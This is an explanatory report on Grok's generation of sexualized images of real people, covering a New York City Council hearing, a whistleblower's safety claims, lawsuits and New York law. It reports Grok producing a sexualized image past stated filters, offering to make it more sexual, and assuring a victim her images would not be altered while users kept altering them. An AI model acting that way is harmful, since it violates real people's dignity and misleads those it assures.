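Menin told SpaceXAI's witness that she "created a sexualized image of herself within seconds using Grok", according to the Council's October 16 release, as quoted by The Riverdale Press. BKReader describes this as a demonstration during the hearing. EFE reports that she revealed what she had been able to do, which is closer to the release and suggests that she made the image beforehand. The difference matters a little because an audience can see how many attempts a live demonstration takes.

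Either way, Grok produced a kind of picture that SpaceXAI had said it would block. The company said its January block covered both the @Grok account and Grok's website and app, so it hardly matters which of these Menin used. If she made the picture shortly before the hearing, she used the image model that SpaceXAI introduced in August, and the picture got past whatever filters the company was running at the time. The most thorough outside tests date from January to March, so a result from October is valuable even though it is a single case.

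Press accounts don't include her prompt or whether she uploaded a photograph, and they describe the picture only as sexualized. That could mean a bikini or full nudity, and full nudity would be a much more serious failure.

Menin also consented to the picture, since she asked for it herself. SpaceXAI could argue that an adult who edits her own photograph harms nobody. That argument would be reasonable if Grok had confirmed who was asking, but the company has acknowledged that it has no process for obtaining consent from the people in such pictures. Unless Menin told Grok that she was the woman in the picture, her request looked the same as a stranger's, and even then there would have been no evidence beyond her statement. The company's policy has no clear exception for self-portraits, so her request may have broken its rules, which Grok did not enforce.

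One image cannot establish a failure rate, but it isn't worthless as evidence of one. Suppose the safeguards fail on a share p of requests like hers, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and it depends heavily on how many attempts there were:

| Share of requests that get through | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
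|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 67% | 67% | over 99% | over 99% |

The bottom row uses the rate that Reuters journalists found in late January, on an older model. If Menin typed one request, a filter that misses only 1% of such requests would have had a 1% chance of producing her picture. If her staff tried twenty wordings and she reported the one that worked, the same filter would have let at least one through almost one time in five. "Within seconds" suggests very few attempts, so the safeguards probably let through a good deal more than 1%, but a single picture can't settle whether the rate is 10% or 67%. Menin would also have had little reason to mention a refusal, which creates a selection effect.

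EFE also reported that Grok offered Menin options to make the picture more sexual. This is potentially more damaging than the image itself, because a filter can miss a user's request by accident, but here Grok suggested the next step. AI products often generate follow-up suggestions automatically from whatever they have just made, which may explain the options. If so, SpaceXAI had apparently failed to apply its rules on real people to the suggestions. However, the detail comes from one news agency's paraphrase, and EFE doesn't say whether Menin accepted any of the options. Grok might have offered a more explicit version and then refused to make it.

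### "Strict controls" and the safety team

SpaceXAI's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified by video. According to press coverage, Menin asked her how the picture was possible given the "strict controls" Grok has in place. Menin was presumably repeating the company's description. EFE summarizes the company's testimony as a claim to be focused on safety.

Sworn testimony of this kind shows what the company is prepared to say in public, but not how well the controls work. The word "strict" could describe either a rule or its enforcement. SpaceXAI's written rule has been strict since August, when it flatly banned undressing real people, while Menin's picture is evidence about enforcement.

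SpaceX had given investors a less reassuring description in the spring, before it sold shares to the public. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the company disclosed in its filing that Grok had generated explicit images of people without their consent, including minors, particularly in "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes with reduced safety filters. According to the entry, SpaceX had also reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. The AI-written summary may be blunter than the filing, and a product can in principle relax its filters for invented adults while keeping strict ones for real people. Still, SpaceX had already warned investors about these images and could have given the Council a fuller answer about them.

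Asked about Menin's picture, Castillo Madrid said her safety team "could look into that specific instance". BKReader reports that she did not directly address the images. Her answer was sensible for someone in government affairs, who would need the prompt, the account and the time of the request to explain what went wrong with one picture, and would not normally have access to them. It also indicates that SpaceXAI had a safety team in October 2026, though not how large the team was or what it worked on. None of the accounts of the hearing reports what the team found, if it looked.

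Castillo Madrid's answer was weak, though, because it treated Menin's picture as an isolated incident when Menin was using it to ask about the controls in general. Outsiders had by then been documenting similar failures for almost ten months, and the answer left open the possibility that the picture was one of many. Castillo Madrid could have told the Council how often the filters fail, or explained why SpaceXAI did not know. The company had described its filters to the Canadian Commissioner in some detail and promised him regular reports with evidence.

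### Devin Kim on staffing and nudity

Devin Kim joined the company in 2024 and left in September 2025. He told the Council that he had built systems used to train Grok, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), a Korea Daily article that draws on the New York broadcaster PIX11. In his most quoted claim, he said that just three of the 200 people in technical jobs at SpaceXAI while he was there (1.5%) worked on AI safety training.

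He was well placed to know, and the number is specific enough that the company could use its personnel records to dispute it. No account of the hearing includes the company disputing it.

Kim's count of three may not include everyone in the company who was working to prevent abusive images. BKReader's phrase is "AI safety training", which most naturally means training the model to behave safely, for example by teaching it to decline certain requests. The count might leave out the engineers who built SpaceXAI's other safeguards, which include classifiers, hash lists and content moderation, and the staff at X who take down posts.

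The dates of Kim's employment also limit his claim. He was there when SpaceXAI introduced photo editing in March 2025 and when Grok Imagine replaced Aurora that July, so his figure covers the period when the company designed the tools that users later abused. He left before the December surge and all the changes that followed it, so he could not know from his own work how many people SpaceXAI assigned to safety in 2026.

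Press reports put the company's safety staff at two or three people, which is close to his figure. The reports may not be independent confirmation, because if reporters relied on former employees, Kim or someone who worked with him may be the source of both numbers. The reports may also define safety staff differently. There is no obvious benchmark either, since a fair comparison would require counting the other four companies' staff in the same way. Under any definition, though, three people would be very few to train a model used by millions.

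A letter described by WIRED offers outside support for the general complaint, but not the number. Its signatories criticize the company for lagging behind the rest of the industry in publishing detailed plans to reduce risks such as cyberattacks. They list the thousands of sexualized images of women and children among the incidents that deserve scrutiny, and want the company to publish a safety and governance plan if it keeps developing frontier models (the most capable ones). Current staffing figures in such a plan would be better evidence than the recollections of someone who left in 2025. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED.

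Kim also told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to EFE, which reported his words in Spanish. That was consistent with Grok's spicy mode, in which SpaceXAI openly offered nudity. Tasteful nudes of adults who don't exist break no obvious rule, but it is unclear from EFE's report whether the company also accepted nudes of real people.

Kim's remark suggests one way the safeguards could have failed. "Tasteful" describes how a picture looks, but a real woman is harmed because she is identifiable and did not agree to the picture. A filter that sorted nudes by taste could allow a flattering, softly lit one of somebody's colleague. The company's policy at the time had a similar weakness, since it banned pornographic likenesses without mentioning undressing. The remark is consistent with that policy, but nobody has shown that engineers ever built a filter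 around taste.

### His dismissal and the lawsuit

Kim says that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, his supervisor, abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County Superior Court in California on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut. The suit alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprinted Reuters article. Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored those instructions.

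He told the Council that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. He also said that when he warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, his boss replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. This is his account of a private conversation, and a court may eventually have to decide whom to believe.

As the press describes it, the lawsuit is about neglect of safety rather than images, and accuses the company of making breaches of the law virtually certain, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction". Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, adds that the complaint cites the 2025 episode in which Grok compared itself to Hitler. Kim worked afterwards on reassessing the model's political bias and its tendency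 to discriminate. His direct experience seems to be mainly with what Grok writes, so he can speak with more authority about the company's priorities than about how its image filters worked.

He also has personal interests at stake. He would gain money if he won his lawsuit, and since June he has been president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI. These interests do not make his testimony false, and he had made his central allegation in court months before the Council summoned anyone. The companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit.

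### What the witness knew about Kim

Castillo Madrid testified that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader. Kang reports that she said she did not know about the matter, and that Menin told journalists after the hearing that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. EFE describes the exchange more mildly, saying that Castillo Madrid declined to discuss why Kim left.

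The difference between those versions matters because a witness's sworn statement that she has never heard of a colleague's dismissal could be false, whereas declining to discuss it asserts nothing. If she did swear that she had never heard of it, Menin's suspicion is understandable. International media had covered the lawsuit in June, and Kim was a witness at the same hearing. It would be odd for a senior manager in government affairs to prepare for sworn testimony without learning who else was going to speak.

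Castillo Madrid's answer was odd, but to convict her of perjury, a prosecutor would have to show that she knew it was untrue. Menin stated a belief and gave no evidence of what the witness knew. SpaceX bought the company five months after Kim left, so Castillo Madrid may never have worked with him. She may also have meant that she had no first-hand knowledge. Careful witnesses often talk that way about a pending lawsuit, though it would have been clearer to say that she could not comment on it.

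The exchange affects how much the Council could rely on the witness's assurances, since it had little besides her word to support them. The exchange is not direct evidence about Grok's images, because a witness's candor doesn't show how well the company's filters work.

### Why Menin and De La Rosa rejected the testimony

Menin called the company's explanations completely unsatisfactory, unacceptable and not credible. According to EFE, her two main reasons were that the picture Grok had made of her did not fit with testimony about the company's focus on safety, and that Kim, an insider, had contradicted the company's account. She also found the witness's reluctance to discuss his dismissal extremely worrying. In the Council's release, she concluded that "self-regulation is not enough".

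The picture is the strongest of these reasons. It was recent, it concerned the product the witness was defending, and SpaceXAI could have checked it against its own records. Kim's evidence is older and comes from someone in litigation with the company. It supports the view that SpaceXAI gave safety a low priority in 2024 and 2025, but it can't show that Castillo Madrid's description of 2026 was wrong.

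De La Rosa gave a broader reason, saying that AI companies had been unable to answer basic questions about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risk of rogue AI, and that it had become clear they could not regulate themselves. She spoke of companies in the plural, so she seems to have meant all four that testified on October 5, which makes it hard to tell which questions SpaceXAI in particular failed to answer. Her criticism also gives some reason to doubt that SpaceXAI's testimony was uniquely bad, although it was the only company that had to be subpoenaed.

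Both politicians had legislation to promote. The week before, Menin had introduced a bill to reward AI whistleblowers, and De La Rosa used the hearing to argue for more public oversight of algorithms. A poor performance by SpaceXAI helped their case. But the Speaker's picture would be evidence of a failed safeguard regardless of her motives.

### SpaceXAI's side

In the available coverage, the company's only defense was to say that it had controls and focused on safety, and to offer to look into the picture. BKReader, The Riverdale Press, EFE and Kang report no later statement from SpaceXAI answering Menin or correcting Kim. The Riverdale Press published its account a week after the hearing, so the company had time to respond.

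The company could have made a better case than its witness did. It could have cited the improved filters it had described to the Canadian Commissioner, or the sharp fall in revealing images that AI Forensics found in January. It could also have objected that no one could judge the controls without knowing how many harmful requests they had stopped, or that Kim's staffing figure was more than a year old. These were fair points, and a technical witness could have argued them in detail.

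But some answers would have invited awkward follow-up questions. If the answer was that refusals are the right measure, members could have asked for the number of refusals, which SpaceXAI has and outsiders don't. If it was that the safety team no longer has three people, they could have asked how many it has now.

### Were the images the center of the dispute?

Judging by the published accounts, Grok's images were not the main subject of the October 5 hearing. The October 16 hearing covered them along with Kim's dismissal and his warnings about weapons. Accounts differ in how much attention they give the images. Kang's article covers explosives, biological weapons and the firing, but doesn't mention images. BKReader and The Riverdale Press give Menin's picture a good deal of space but also cover whistleblowers, and The Riverdale Press reports De La Rosa's wider list of concerns. CBS News'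 *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* treats the subject as AI safety in general, as its title suggests.

The images were nevertheless central to Menin's judgment that the testimony was not credible. They were probably also the easiest of the risks to demonstrate at a hearing, because a council member can check in seconds whether Grok will make a sexualized picture of her. The Council had no safe way to test whether Grok would help somebody make a biological weapon, and nobody could show in an afternoon whether a future model might escape human control, so on those subjects it had to weigh Kim's word against the company's.

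The picture gives the Council a reason to ask for evidence about weapons safeguards instead of accepting another assurance of strict controls. It does not prove Kim's other warnings, because a company can use separate safeguards for images and for instructions on building weapons, and may take much more care over one than the other.

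## Lawsuits over who is responsible for Grok's images

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who lives in New York City and has a son with Elon Musk, sued SpaceXAI in New York State Supreme Court on January 15, 2026. The day before, the company had announced that @Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothing. The rulings reported since then mostly concern where her case should be heard, not whether the company is responsible for Grok's images.

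### What St. Clair alleges

St. Clair's complaint describes some Grok images that showed her as "a child stripped down to a string bikini" and others that put her adult self in explicit sexual positions, according to TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*. When she objected, Grok replied that nobody would use or alter her images again without her explicit consent, but users kept making such images. A chatbot's written reply doesn't by itself change an image filter, so this one may have done nothing to protect her, but it is useful to her as evidence that she had warned the company.

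She also alleges retaliation. X took away her premium subscription and verification checkmark and stopped her from earning money on an account with a million followers, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. No court has yet tested these claims.

One of St. Clair's legal theories is that Grok is a defective product, "unreasonably dangerous as designed". Another is public nuisance, which means interference with a right that the whole public shares. In New York, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in a different way from everyone else. That may be why her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, stressed that nobody had suffered more from Grok's images than St. Clair.

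### The fight over Texas

On the day St. Clair sued, SpaceXAI had the case moved from state court to federal court in New York. It also sued her in a federal court in Texas for breach of contract, claiming damages of more than $75,000. Most federal cases between citizens of different states must involve more than that amount, so the figure is little indication of what the company thinks it lost. SpaceXAI argues that when she opened an account, she accepted terms of service that require her to bring any dispute with the company in that federal court or in the state courts of Tarrant County, Texas.

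The New York judge denied her request for an immediate restraining order but told the company to explain why the court should not grant one later. The judge also asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

Part of the contract dispute is about St. Clair's pleas to Grok to take the pictures down, which the company treats as use of its product. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports Goldberg's two arguments, that users could have made the images even if St. Clair had never touched a SpaceXAI product, and that she wrote to Grok under duress. One of the altered photographs showed her toddler's backpack, and she had told Grok to "REMOVE IT!!!" The first argument is appealing, but the clause the company quotes covers "any disputes" between her and SpaceXAI, which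 may be broad enough to include harm unrelated to her own use. The second raises a problem for other victims too, since asking Grok for help is an obvious thing to do when Grok has posted the picture.

The judge later ordered the transfer. St. Clair asked the federal appeals court for New York to issue a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court's clear error. In the latest reported New York ruling, from July, the judge refused to pause the transfer while that petition was pending because St. Clair had not shown it was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

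The company's own suit is before Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas. In April, St. Clair asked him to dismiss it as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, and in August the company asked him to let it proceed.

KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reported that X has directed users to the northern Texas courts since November 2024, although its headquarters in Bastrop is outside that district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called this "a form of judge shopping". O'Connor has presided over two other suits connected to Musk, and his 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock. Tesla isn't a party to St. Clair's dispute, and owning its shares doesn't show bias, but the choice of district has made some plaintiffs suspicious.

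The move could also affect the outcome. If a valid contract clause sent St. Clair's case to Texas, the court there would use Texas rules to decide which state's law applies. Texas law requires a plaintiff with a design claim to prove that a safer alternative design existed, while New York law treats a safer design as one factor in weighing a product's risks against its usefulness.

Judges in California have been less willing to transfer cases to Texas. On August 13, a federal judge in San José refused to transfer *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy class action over Grok that isn't about sexualized images. She found that neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen made the terms conspicuous enough to form a contract with the user, as PPC Land reported. In late September, another California judge declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action over sexualized images, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker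 Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

These decisions don't necessarily conflict with the one in New York, because whether a user agreed to a contract depends on what the user saw and clicked, and the screens differed between services and over time. According to KQED, the company told the San José court that three of the plaintiffs had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about X's new terms, and that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen.

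### Whose content is a picture that Grok makes?

In any of these courts, SpaceXAI's most obvious defense is Section 230. The argument that the law does not protect the company runs as follows:

1. Section 230 protects a service against claims that treat it as the publisher of content that somebody else provided.
2. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider.
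3. When a user asks for an edit, Grok generates the new picture, and SpaceXAI built and runs Grok.
4. SpaceXAI is therefore at least partly responsible for creating the picture, so Section 230 does not protect it against claims over that picture.

St. Clair's complaint makes this argument, describing Grok's material as the company's own creation, according to The Verge. Its first two steps closely follow the statute. The dispute is mainly about whether a company that runs the software that makes a picture is responsible for what is unlawful about it.

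SpaceXAI can reply that the user chooses the photograph and decides what to do with it. On this view, Grok is a very capable photo editor, and nobody holds the maker of ordinary editing software responsible for every fake made with it. The company's lawsuits fit this position. In July it sued a user, alleging that he had broken its terms by converting "non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit images", as Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

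A federal appeals court in California considered a similar question in 2008, in a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding someone to share a home. The court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site lost its protection for questions that made users state their sex and sexual orientation, because it had helped to develop potentially discriminatory listings, but kept it for a box in which users could write whatever they liked. SpaceXAI could compare Grok's empty prompt field to that box, since the idea of undressing someone comes from the user.

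The comparison holds only until the user submits a prompt. Roommates.com displayed the words that people had typed, whereas Grok turns "put her in a bikini" into a realistic picture of a body that appeared in neither the prompt nor the photograph. The victim is complaining about that picture, which SpaceXAI's model made. Making it seems to be a substantial contribution under the 2008 test, although a court could still decide that the user's instruction matters more.

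Responsibility may also vary from one picture to the next. If a user uploads an explicit photograph and has Grok change only the wallpaper, the sexual content came from the user. SpaceXAI's responsibility is much clearer if Grok itself offers to make a picture more sexual, as EFE reported it did in a test by Council Speaker Julie Menin.

None of the reported rulings in the Grok lawsuits decides whether Section 230 protects material an AI system generates. In 2023, during argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not, but his remark was not a ruling.

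A federal court in Alabama has treated Pornhub as a content provider without immunity, even though users upload videos to the site. In May 2025, a new judge in that case refused to let Pornhub appeal early, according to *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM* on Eric Goldman's blog. If a site can lose immunity for videos its users upload, a company whose own software makes the images looks more exposed to liability. But the decision depended on evidence about Pornhub's own conduct, and it doesn't bind courts in New York, California or Texas.

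X's position is more complicated than SpaceXAI's. Section 230 protects a service from liability for what "another" provider supplies, and X Corp. is legally separate from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. X could therefore argue that it merely hosted pictures posted by SpaceXAI's @Grok account. A plaintiff would answer that the two companies are one business and that X built Grok into its network. If a user downloads a Grok picture and reposts it, X has a more ordinary claim to protection.

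Section 230 is only a defense, so if SpaceXAI lost it, a plaintiff would still have to prove that the company broke some other law.

### Treating Grok as a defective product

Under the product-design theory, SpaceXAI's wrongdoing came earlier, when it released an image generator without adequate safeguards. A plaintiff can then argue that she is suing over the design rather than anything the company published. The Verge describes similar claims against social networks as an attempt to get around Section 230.

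According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*, a New York plaintiff must prove that the company marketed a product whose design was not reasonably safe and that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. The jury weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers.

Baldocchi takes the test from *Hoover v. New Holland*, a 2014 decision by New York's highest court. A tractor-driven digger had badly injured a teenage girl after its owner removed a worn safety shield. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, because the jury could find that the shield should have been more durable. St. Clair can use the case to argue that a user's conduct doesn't automatically excuse a poor design.

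To show that a safer design was possible, she can point to the three competing systems that refused Reuters' requests and to the Canadian Commissioner's conclusion that a safer generator would have cost about the same. The restrictions that SpaceXAI introduced in January may help her less, because federal rules generally bar using later safety improvements to prove that a design was defective. The rules do allow such evidence to show that an improvement was feasible if the company denies it.

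SpaceXAI can attack the theory by arguing that Grok is a service, not a product, since most product law developed around physical goods. A federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument in 2025, when she let design claims over Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead. The company can also argue that stricter filters would refuse too many harmless edits. That is a reasonable point, but SpaceXAI has not published the numbers needed to support it.

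Its third argument would be that the people who asked for pictures of St. Clair caused the harm, because they acted deliberately, unlike the owner of a farm machine with a worn shield. Someone else's deliberate act can break the causal link between a company's mistake and an injury, but usually not when the risk of that act is what made the design unsafe. SpaceXAI had listed sexual exploitation as a possible misuse in its own risk assessment, so it would struggle to call these requests unforeseeable.

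The kind of harm St. Clair describes, "serious pain and mental distress", could also be a difficulty, because product liability cases usually involve a physical injury.

Plaintiffs have few simpler routes to compensation. The federal Take It Down Act criminalizes publishing such images and requires platforms to remove them on request, but it gives victims no right to damages. In January 2026, the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims collect at least $150,000. Baldocchi describes the bill as aimed at individuals who knowingly make or share the images, so it might not apply to the maker of the image generator.

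### The class actions in California

The class action that the San José judge declined to transfer has four plaintiffs, all suing under pseudonyms. A woman from South Carolina says she posted a fully clothed photograph on X on January 2 and found Grok's altered version there the next day. An Ohio plaintiff alleges at least six altered images in two days, and a man from New Jersey says he found two after posting a shirtless photograph. The fourth, also from South Carolina, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize childhood pictures of her. Those pictures never appeared on X, and the complaint doesn't describe her as an X user, so X's terms seem unlikely to bind her.

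The complaint's theories include design defect, manufacturing defect and negligence, according to the ABA Journal. A product has a design defect if it is unsafe even when it works as its maker intended, and a manufacturing defect if it does not match the maker's own design. The negligence claim is that the company failed to take reasonable care by leaving out standard safety measures. Musk's explanation that unexpected results were bugs might help against the design claim, but it is close to an admission that Grok did not work as intended.

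The three teenagers from Tennessee sued in the same federal district on March 16. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), says that someone used their real photographs to make child sexual abuse material with Grok, and that SpaceXAI also profited by licensing its technology to other apps. If the pictures came through another company's app, the plaintiffs will have to show that SpaceXAI is responsible for what its model produces there.

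Besides claiming strict liability and negligence, the plaintiffs accuse SpaceXAI of producing, distributing and possessing abuse material. Some of their claims use Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child exploitation crimes sue for damages. They also accuse the company of benefiting from sex trafficking, and Congress has exempted some trafficking claims from Section 230. These claims could bring larger awards than a design claim, but they may require proof of what the company knew. AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs describe the limit on free users, which SpaceXAI had presented as a safeguard, as a way to profit from the feature.

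An amended complaint filed in the summer added two plaintiffs. Lieff Cabraser says that one plaintiff's stepfather turned a photograph of her at age 11 into about 7,000 explicit images and traded them online. A relative of the other plaintiff's classmate allegedly used a picture from her eighth-grade graduation. The complaint also names Stability AI as a defendant over apps that other developers built on its Stable Diffusion image models.

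The amended complaint also adds allegations about what SpaceXAI did after the abuse. US companies must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the national center that collects such reports. According to the complaint, NCMEC found that police could not act on 90% of SpaceXAI's reports because the reports left out information about the user. In the stepfather's case, the company allegedly sent only the original, innocent photograph and then ignored investigators for weeks. If true, this undermines SpaceXAI's position that the proper remedy is to prosecute users, because police need the company's records to find them. The 90% figure comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, so the company may dispute it.

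Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, called the Tennessee case a possible test of Section 230. A separate proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that SpaceXAI used Grok's abusive output to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, the British politician who testified to the Council, sued SpaceXAI in June 2026 for misuse of private information. In England, a claimant has to show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the court then weighs her privacy against the defendant's freedom of expression. English judges have held that private information can be protected even if it is false, so SpaceXAI may not succeed if it argues that a fake picture reveals nothing true about her.

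Asato's English claim doesn't depend on whether Grok is a defective product, and Section 230, a US law, does not govern it. In a US court filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes a suit by a critic of Musk, apparently Asato, over images of her "being chlorophormed and prepared for sexual assault". The freedom-of-expression argument looks weak for images like these, but Asato still has to connect the company, not only its users, to the misuse.

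### What governments have done

California was the first state to act. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on January 14 and sent SpaceXAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, from the California Attorney General's Office, lists both creating illegal images and "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. Bonta could therefore pursue the company even if a court decided that the user was the main creator, though Section 230 might then be a stronger defense. KQED reported in the autumn that his investigation was continuing.

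On March 24, Baltimore sued xAI in the city's circuit court under consumer protection law. The city's lawyers said Baltimore was the largest city to sue the company over deepfakes, according to Stempel (2026), in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*. This kind of claim suits a government because it concerns how a company sells its product to the public, so the plaintiff doesn't need to be someone shown in an image.

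New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Musk personally on December 1, along with SpaceXAI, X and SpaceX. The 83-page complaint, quoted in Vikram's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026), alleges that Grok "created and provided" abuse material to users in the state, some of it depicting real children who live there. It also alleges dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans. The word "created" matters because it describes SpaceXAI, and not just its users, as a content provider.

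To hold Musk liable, the state will probably have to show that he took part in the decisions that caused the harm, since owning or running a company is not normally enough. The evidence is mixed. Baldocchi cites reporting that Musk objected internally to Grok's guardrails, but Devin Kim says in his employment suit that Musk expected proper safety testing and a co-founder ignored him.

The table shows the main actions as of early December 2026. All the claims in it remain allegations.

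| Who brought it | Where | Main theory | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | New York, with a transfer to Texas ordered | Defective design, public nuisance | Judge refused in July to delay the transfer |
| Four anonymous plaintiffs | Federal court, San José | Product defects, negligence | Judge refused in September to pause or move it |
| Tennessee teenagers and two others | Federal court, northern California | Child exploitation and trafficking laws, product liability, negligence | Amended in the summer |
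| Jess Asato | High Court, London | Misuse of private information | Filed in June |
| Baltimore | City circuit court | Consumer protection | Filed in March |
| Virginia and Oregon | Separate suits by the two states | Consumer protection in Virginia's case | Filed in November |
| New Mexico | State court, Santa Fe | Creating and providing illegal images | Filed on December 1 |
| California's attorney general | Investigation | State laws on intimate images, child abuse material and unfair competition | Open, with a cease-and-desist letter sent |

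### New York's attorney general

In January 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James joined a letter to SpaceXAI from 35 attorneys general, representing 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, lists the signatories and their demands. They wanted the company to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remove existing ones, and act against the users responsible. They also wanted every X user to be able to control whether Grok could edit their content.

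The letter put SpaceXAI on notice, which could matter in a later case over images Grok made after January. It did not order the company to do anything or impose a penalty.

New Mexico and Oregon also signed the letter and have since sued. James is not publicly known to have sued over Grok's images, but her office can investigate a company without announcing it.

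## What New York law can require of an image generator

New York law mainly regulates people who share nude or sexual pictures. It places fewer duties on the networks that carry the pictures, and very few on the companies whose software made them. None of the intimate-image laws in force in New York covers a picture of a real woman edited to show her in a bikini, although requests for such edits made Grok notorious. City and state politicians have plans for AI, but few concern images. The closest model for a law on AI images is Minnesota's ban on "nudification", which has been on hold since October 2 while SpaceXAI challenges it in court.

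### Intimate images of adults

The main state crime is defined in section 245.15 of the Penal Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Unlawful dissemination or publication of an intimate image*. The offender must intentionally share a picture that shows an identifiable person with an intimate part exposed or engaged in sexual conduct. The offender must also intend to harm that person's "emotional, financial or physical welfare", and must have known, or had reason to know, that the person did not consent. The section expressly includes images "created or altered by digitization", so it can apply even if Grok invented the body.

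Each of these conditions excludes some cases. A user who makes a picture and keeps it to himself commits no crime under this section. One who posts it as a joke can deny that he meant any harm. The section defines an intimate part as the naked genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, so a picture of someone whose swimwear covers these areas does not show one. A 2025 bill, published by the legislative tracker LegiPlex, would replace the section with four new ones but keep this definition.

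The section is hard to apply to public replies by @Grok. The user who requests the picture has a motive to hurt the victim, but the company, which has no such motive, publishes it through its own account. A prosecutor could argue that the user caused the publication, which seems right, but that argument would not make SpaceXAI liable.

New York City has its own misdemeanor, section 10-180 of the Administrative Code. A comparison of the city and state crimes by the National Women's Law Center (2020) lists the city penalty as up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The victim can also sue the offender. But the city's law applies to someone who obtained an intimate image from the person it shows, typically a former partner, and a stranger who generates one with Grok has not done so.

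Two sections of the state's Civil Rights Law let victims sue. Section 52-b, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication*, covers both sharing an intimate image and threatening to share it. It allows suits against an individual who acted to harass, annoy or alarm the victim, so a company is not an obvious defendant. It also requires that the image "was taken" when the victim could reasonably expect it to remain private. A defendant could argue that a generated image doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody took it and the victim may have posted the original photograph herself. A later subdivision, on the New York State Senate's website, is more useful against X because it lets the victim ask a court to order a website to remove the image.

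Section 52-c, in force since 2021, specifically addresses sexual deepfakes. A victim can sue any "person" who publishes the material and knew, or should have known, that the individual shown did not consent. The victim need not prove an intent to harm, and only a signed agreement counts as consent. Of the state's intimate-image laws, this one most nearly applies to SpaceXAI, at least when @Grok posts a nude of a real woman. However, the section defines the material as part of an "audio visual work", which describes Grok's videos better than its still pictures, and SpaceXAI would raise Section 230 as a defense.

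The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", an AI-made intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the image shows an adult, the government must prove that the person did not consent and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The federal crime is broader than New York's because someone who posted the image as a joke is guilty if it harmed the victim. The maximum sentence is two years. Like the state law, the act requires publication or a threat to publish, and it applies only to images of uncovered intimate parts or sexual acts.

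Since May 19, 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. X clearly has to comply. It is less clear whether Grok's own website and app do, because the duty applies to services that mainly offer a forum for users' content, and Grok is mainly a tool for creating content.

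The removal duty suits leaked photographs better than generated ones. Repeating a prompt produces a new version, not an identical copy, so the victim may have to find and report each one. Forty-eight hours is also a long time for a picture to stay directly under her own post.

### Sexual images of minors

Federal law on child sexual abuse material is much stricter. Possessing it is a crime, so a user who makes an illegal picture of a child breaks the law even if they show it to nobody. The definition covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in it.

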